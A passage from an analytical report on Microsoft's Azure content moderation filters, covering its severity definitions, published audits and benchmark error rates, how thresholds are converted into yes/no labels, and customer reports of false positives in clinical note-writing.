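Microsoft draws a clearer line for images. It rates death in a historical, educational or funerary setting as low severity, but genocide and mass killing in such settings as medium. The default filter should therefore allow a photograph of a state funeral and block a textbook's photograph of a massacre.

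In the self-harm category, the definitions of low and medium severity both include "personal experiences". The low definition mentions seeking professional help, and the medium one mentions wishes and fantasies. But an account that only describes harming oneself years ago fits both, so the default filter may block one such account and pass another.

The default filter allows stereotypes because Microsoft rates them as low-severity hate. This may be under-blocking, since Microsoft's definition of medium severity includes describing a group as "inferior or deficient", which some stereotypes do, such as the claim that women are bad drivers. The filter may also block too little in the violence category, where Microsoft's example of low severity is a claim that physical punishment doesn't harm children. A parenting site might want to block that claim.

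Lowering the threshold would catch more of this content, along with quoted slurs in research papers and violent scenes in novels. Because of the odd definition of low-severity hate, it could also catch statements that defend minorities, even though Microsoft's example of safe text is a statement that police should not kill Black people because of their skin colour.

### Audits of the older service

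The largest published audit of a Microsoft moderation service tested Azure Content Moderator, the product that Content Safety replaced. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025) sent about five million queries to five companies' services between March and August 2024, after Microsoft had deprecated Content Moderator. They used version 1.0 of the Content Moderator interface, which had no hate category. For each service, the researchers picked the categories that best matched a dataset's labels and took the highest score among them.

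All the texts were in English, and half of each dataset was hateful. The table gives Microsoft's error rates.

| Dataset | Type of text | Number of texts | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate, partly AI-generated | 7,800 | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Civil Comments | Long online comments | 50,000 | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| HateXplain | Short texts with explicit hate | 14,000 | 61.2% | 10.3% |
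| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Implicit hate and stereotypes | 33,000 | 32% | 42% |

Content Moderator seems to have relied heavily on individual words. In HateXplain, "gay" and "loser" were among the words that contributed most to its false positives. It missed almost two thirds of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, which often contain no slur. In a sample of errors that the researchers read, 27% of Microsoft's false positives were neutral statements that mentioned a minority group, and 7% were replies criticising hate speech. Of the missed hateful texts in the sample, 28% were implicit, while unusual spellings accounted for only 3%.

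Results varied by target group. Hartmann and colleagues measured how well each service ranks hateful texts above harmless ones, with 50% being no better than guessing. On ToxiGen, Microsoft scored 71% for texts about women, 57% for Latin Americans and 49% for LGBTQIA+ people. On Civil Comments, it scored 73% for women but 58% for Black people, the lowest of the five services for that group. The gaps were smaller on HateXplain, where scores ranged from 72% for Black people to 81% for Asian people.

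Differences like these could arise because texts about one group are harder to judge, so the researchers also swapped only the group named in each sentence, for example replacing "gay" with "straight". LGBTQIA+ terms raised the hate score in every service, which is better evidence of bias because the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, adds little independent support. They reported almost identical error rates for Microsoft on ToxiGen and on a set of 50,000 online comments. They also tested 50,000 texts from MegaSpeech, a dataset expanded with generative AI. Microsoft's service flagged 16.9% of the harmless texts and missed 41.9% of the hateful ones.

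None of these percentages can be applied to Content Safety, which has different classifiers and a category for hate. The types of error are still worth testing for, because all five services had trouble with implicit hate and harmless mentions of minorities.

Hate speech is rare on a real platform, so even a moderate false positive rate produces far more wrong flags for each correct one than in a dataset that is half hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, if Content Moderator had the same error rates as on Civil Comments, it would catch about 210 hateful tweets in every 100,000 tweets and wrongly flag about 20,000 others.

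Tonneau and colleagues tested hate speech classifiers, none of them a Microsoft service, and found no threshold that caught most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless text. The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so human moderators could start there. This supports Microsoft's argument that scores can help moderators set priorities. But Content Safety returns at most eight levels and no measure of confidence, so moderators can't use it to rank posts within a level.

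### Tests of Azure AI Content Safety

Meta tested Content Safety in 2023, when it introduced a rival classifier. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) collected 13,997 prompts, each with a response. Meta's in-house testers labelled the prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and the researchers kept a quarter of the data for the comparison. Content Safety caught 51.5% of the unsafe prompts, and 78.8% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. Given the share of safe prompts in the data, these figures imply that it flagged about 13% of the safe ones. It caught 56.4% of the unsafe responses.

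Much of what Content Safety missed was outside its scope. More than half of the unsafe prompts were about planning crimes such as theft, and others were about drugs. Microsoft has no category for either. Content Safety caught 41% of the crime prompts and 11% of the drug prompts, but these figures are little evidence of how well it applies Microsoft's definitions. On violence and hate, which it does cover, it caught 78% of the prompts but only 37% of the responses. Catching 37% is a poor result for a service that companies use to check their chatbots' responses, although Meta's definitions of violence and hate differ from Microsoft's.

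Content Safety caught 96% of the self-harm prompts, but only 9% of the prompts counted as flagged were about self-harm. The 9% is probably an artefact of the method. Judging from the numbers, Inan and colleagues seem to have counted every safe prompt that Content Safety flagged, for any reason, as a false positive for self-harm. That would mean comparing about two dozen self-harm prompts with roughly 230 false positives from all four categories.

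### Turning severity into yes or no

Benchmarks usually label text as either harmful or harmless, so researchers have to convert Microsoft's severity levels into those two labels before they can count errors. The threshold they choose changes the error counts.

Inan and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 6 and kept the one that gave the best precision on each dataset. (If the service returned only 0, 2, 4 and 6, these six thresholds amount to three, since 1 and 2, for example, flag the same texts.) They did not report which threshold they kept, so customers can't tell whether the error rates apply to the default filter.

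*Aetheria* (2025), which proposes a moderation system based on debate between AI agents, uses a stricter rule in its comparison. It counts a text as harmful if Content Safety scores it 2 or more in any category. Microsoft gives a 2 to both "I hate you" and its sentence about Oedipus. If a benchmark labels the insult harmful and the literary sentence harmless, this rule produces one correct flag and one false positive. With the same scores, the default filter would pass both, producing one miss and no false positive. The stricter rule also creates four chances for a false positive on each text, because a flag in any category counts.

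*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, converts Content Safety's full severity scale to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Level 3 becomes 0.429 and level 4 becomes 0.572, so a cutoff of 0.5 matches Microsoft's default threshold. These severity numbers are hard to compare with OpenAI's scores, which measure confidence. A benchmark that ranks texts by score may give Content Safety a lower result for correctly rating an insult as mild.

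Language is another source of error. Microsoft has tested Content Safety in eight languages, which do not include Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which introduces a moderation model for localised multilingual content, compares Content Safety with OpenAI's service. Depending on the category and test set, Content Safety scored between 16.8 and 65.7 out of 100, and OpenAI's service between 19.6 and 91.9. Part of this spread may come from mismatched categories, because the paper compares Microsoft's single hate category with insults and with two levels of hate.

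### What customers report

Complaints on Microsoft's help forum show what kinds of work the filter disrupts, and several come from healthcare. They aren't a measure of how common errors are, because customers whose requests go through have little reason to post.

In *Azure OpenAI*, Müller (2025) describes developing software to write up psychologists' notes. The filter blocked routine phrases that clinicians have to record, such as "no self-injury intentions". Müller had customised the filters and asked for an exemption for self-harm, but saw no change. Medicine is a safe context in Microsoft's definitions, and the phrase means that the patient does not intend self-harm, so blocking it looks like a classifier error.

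Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*, describes an AI agent that turned doctors' appointments into structured notes. The agent sometimes stopped before finishing, even though Elhanafy had already chosen the lowest level of blocking for self-harm.

Two medical studies give slightly firmer evidence, since neither was written to complain about the filter. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* reports that the content filter prevented GPT-4 on Azure from giving a usable answer for three of 200 emergency department notes. At that rate, 1.5%, a hospital processing 1,000 notes a day would have about 15 gaps to fill by hand. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the default filter blocked prompts whose language it classified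 as violent, and the team solved the problem with a custom configuration.

Complaints also come from outside medicine. *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering* (9 Spl, 2023) describes the filter blocking a text that seemed ordinary during an analysis of survey answers. *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* (Pierre-Yves, 2025) reports false positives involving a French instruction that told a chatbot to ask whether users preferred the formal or informal word for "you". French is one of the eight tested languages, and none of the four categories covers forms of address.

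In *Updates to content filtering?*, Donoher (2025) describes using GPT-4 to convert injury reports into structured data. In July 2025 the filter blocked the same prompt for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time. A few weeks later the prompt passed every time, although Donoher had not changed the prompt, the model or the filter settings.

Donoher suspected that descriptions of injuries had triggered the filter. Microsoft lists accidental self-injury as safe, so if the reports described accidents, the classifier was wrong. But a fixed classifier should give the same text the same score every time, so an error alone doesn't explain the 60%. Microsoft may have been running more than one version of the classifier at once, or the model's varying completions may have triggered some of the blocks.

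### What the replies leave unsolved

Microsoft usually advises customers to adjust the thresholds. This worked for the team writing discharge summaries, and it is the right remedy when a customer disagrees with a definition. It works less well for classifier errors, because a higher threshold lets through harmful text along with the misjudged notes. If the classifier rates a harmless phrase as high severity, no threshold will let it pass.

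The advice can also fail to address a complaint. Rehman (2025), in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, asked how to stop the filter from interfering with phone numbers, which belong to none of the four harm categories. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff suggested adjusting the severity settings for each category, but added that the default filter might continue to block some content even after Rehman attached a custom one. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's configuration guide, in which customers replace the default settings with their own.

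Customers can also apply for modified content filters. In 2023, a Microsoft employee advised 9 Spl to apply, without discussing why the filter had blocked the survey text. That advice is less useful now that Microsoft accepts applications only from managed customers. Approval also removes the filter's effect without making the classifier more accurate, so a clinic that uses it to keep harmless notes from being blocked loses protection against harmful completions.

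A moderator on Microsoft's external staff gave Müller a fuller answer, acknowledging that the system can wrongly treat clinical statements as unsafe and saying that Microsoft allows exceptions for tightly controlled medical settings. Until an exception was granted, the moderator suggested, clinicians could review transcripts and send the model only approved or redacted passages. But redaction could remove phrases that the notes must contain, and a doctor's approval doesn't change how the classifier scores a sentence. The moderator also proposed labelling each text as a clinical note, but warned that this might not work.

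In its *Transparency Note*, Microsoft says there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" for Content Safety, because accuracy depends on the customer's content. It tells customers to measure error rates on their own data and check whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. This is sound advice, but it leaves the work to each customer, and Microsoft could still publish results for standard datasets.

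Microsoft suggests that customers start with 50 texts or images per category and then repeat the process. A sample of 50 can reveal frequent errors but can miss rare ones. If the filter wrongly blocks 1.5% of a hospital's notes, a test of 50 notes has a 47% chance of finding no errors.

Test results can also go out of date without notice. A volunteer moderator told Donoher that Microsoft has no public log of changes to the classifiers and can adjust them without changing the API version. The volunteer does not speak for Microsoft, but Donoher had also looked for a log and found none.

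The request header the volunteer mentioned selects a filter configuration for each call, which is useful for comparing thresholds, but it does not select a version of the classifier. Donoher therefore could not have used it to find out whether Microsoft had changed anything. Regular retests would show when the scores changed, but if the blocks returned, Donoher still could not switch back to an earlier version of the classifier.
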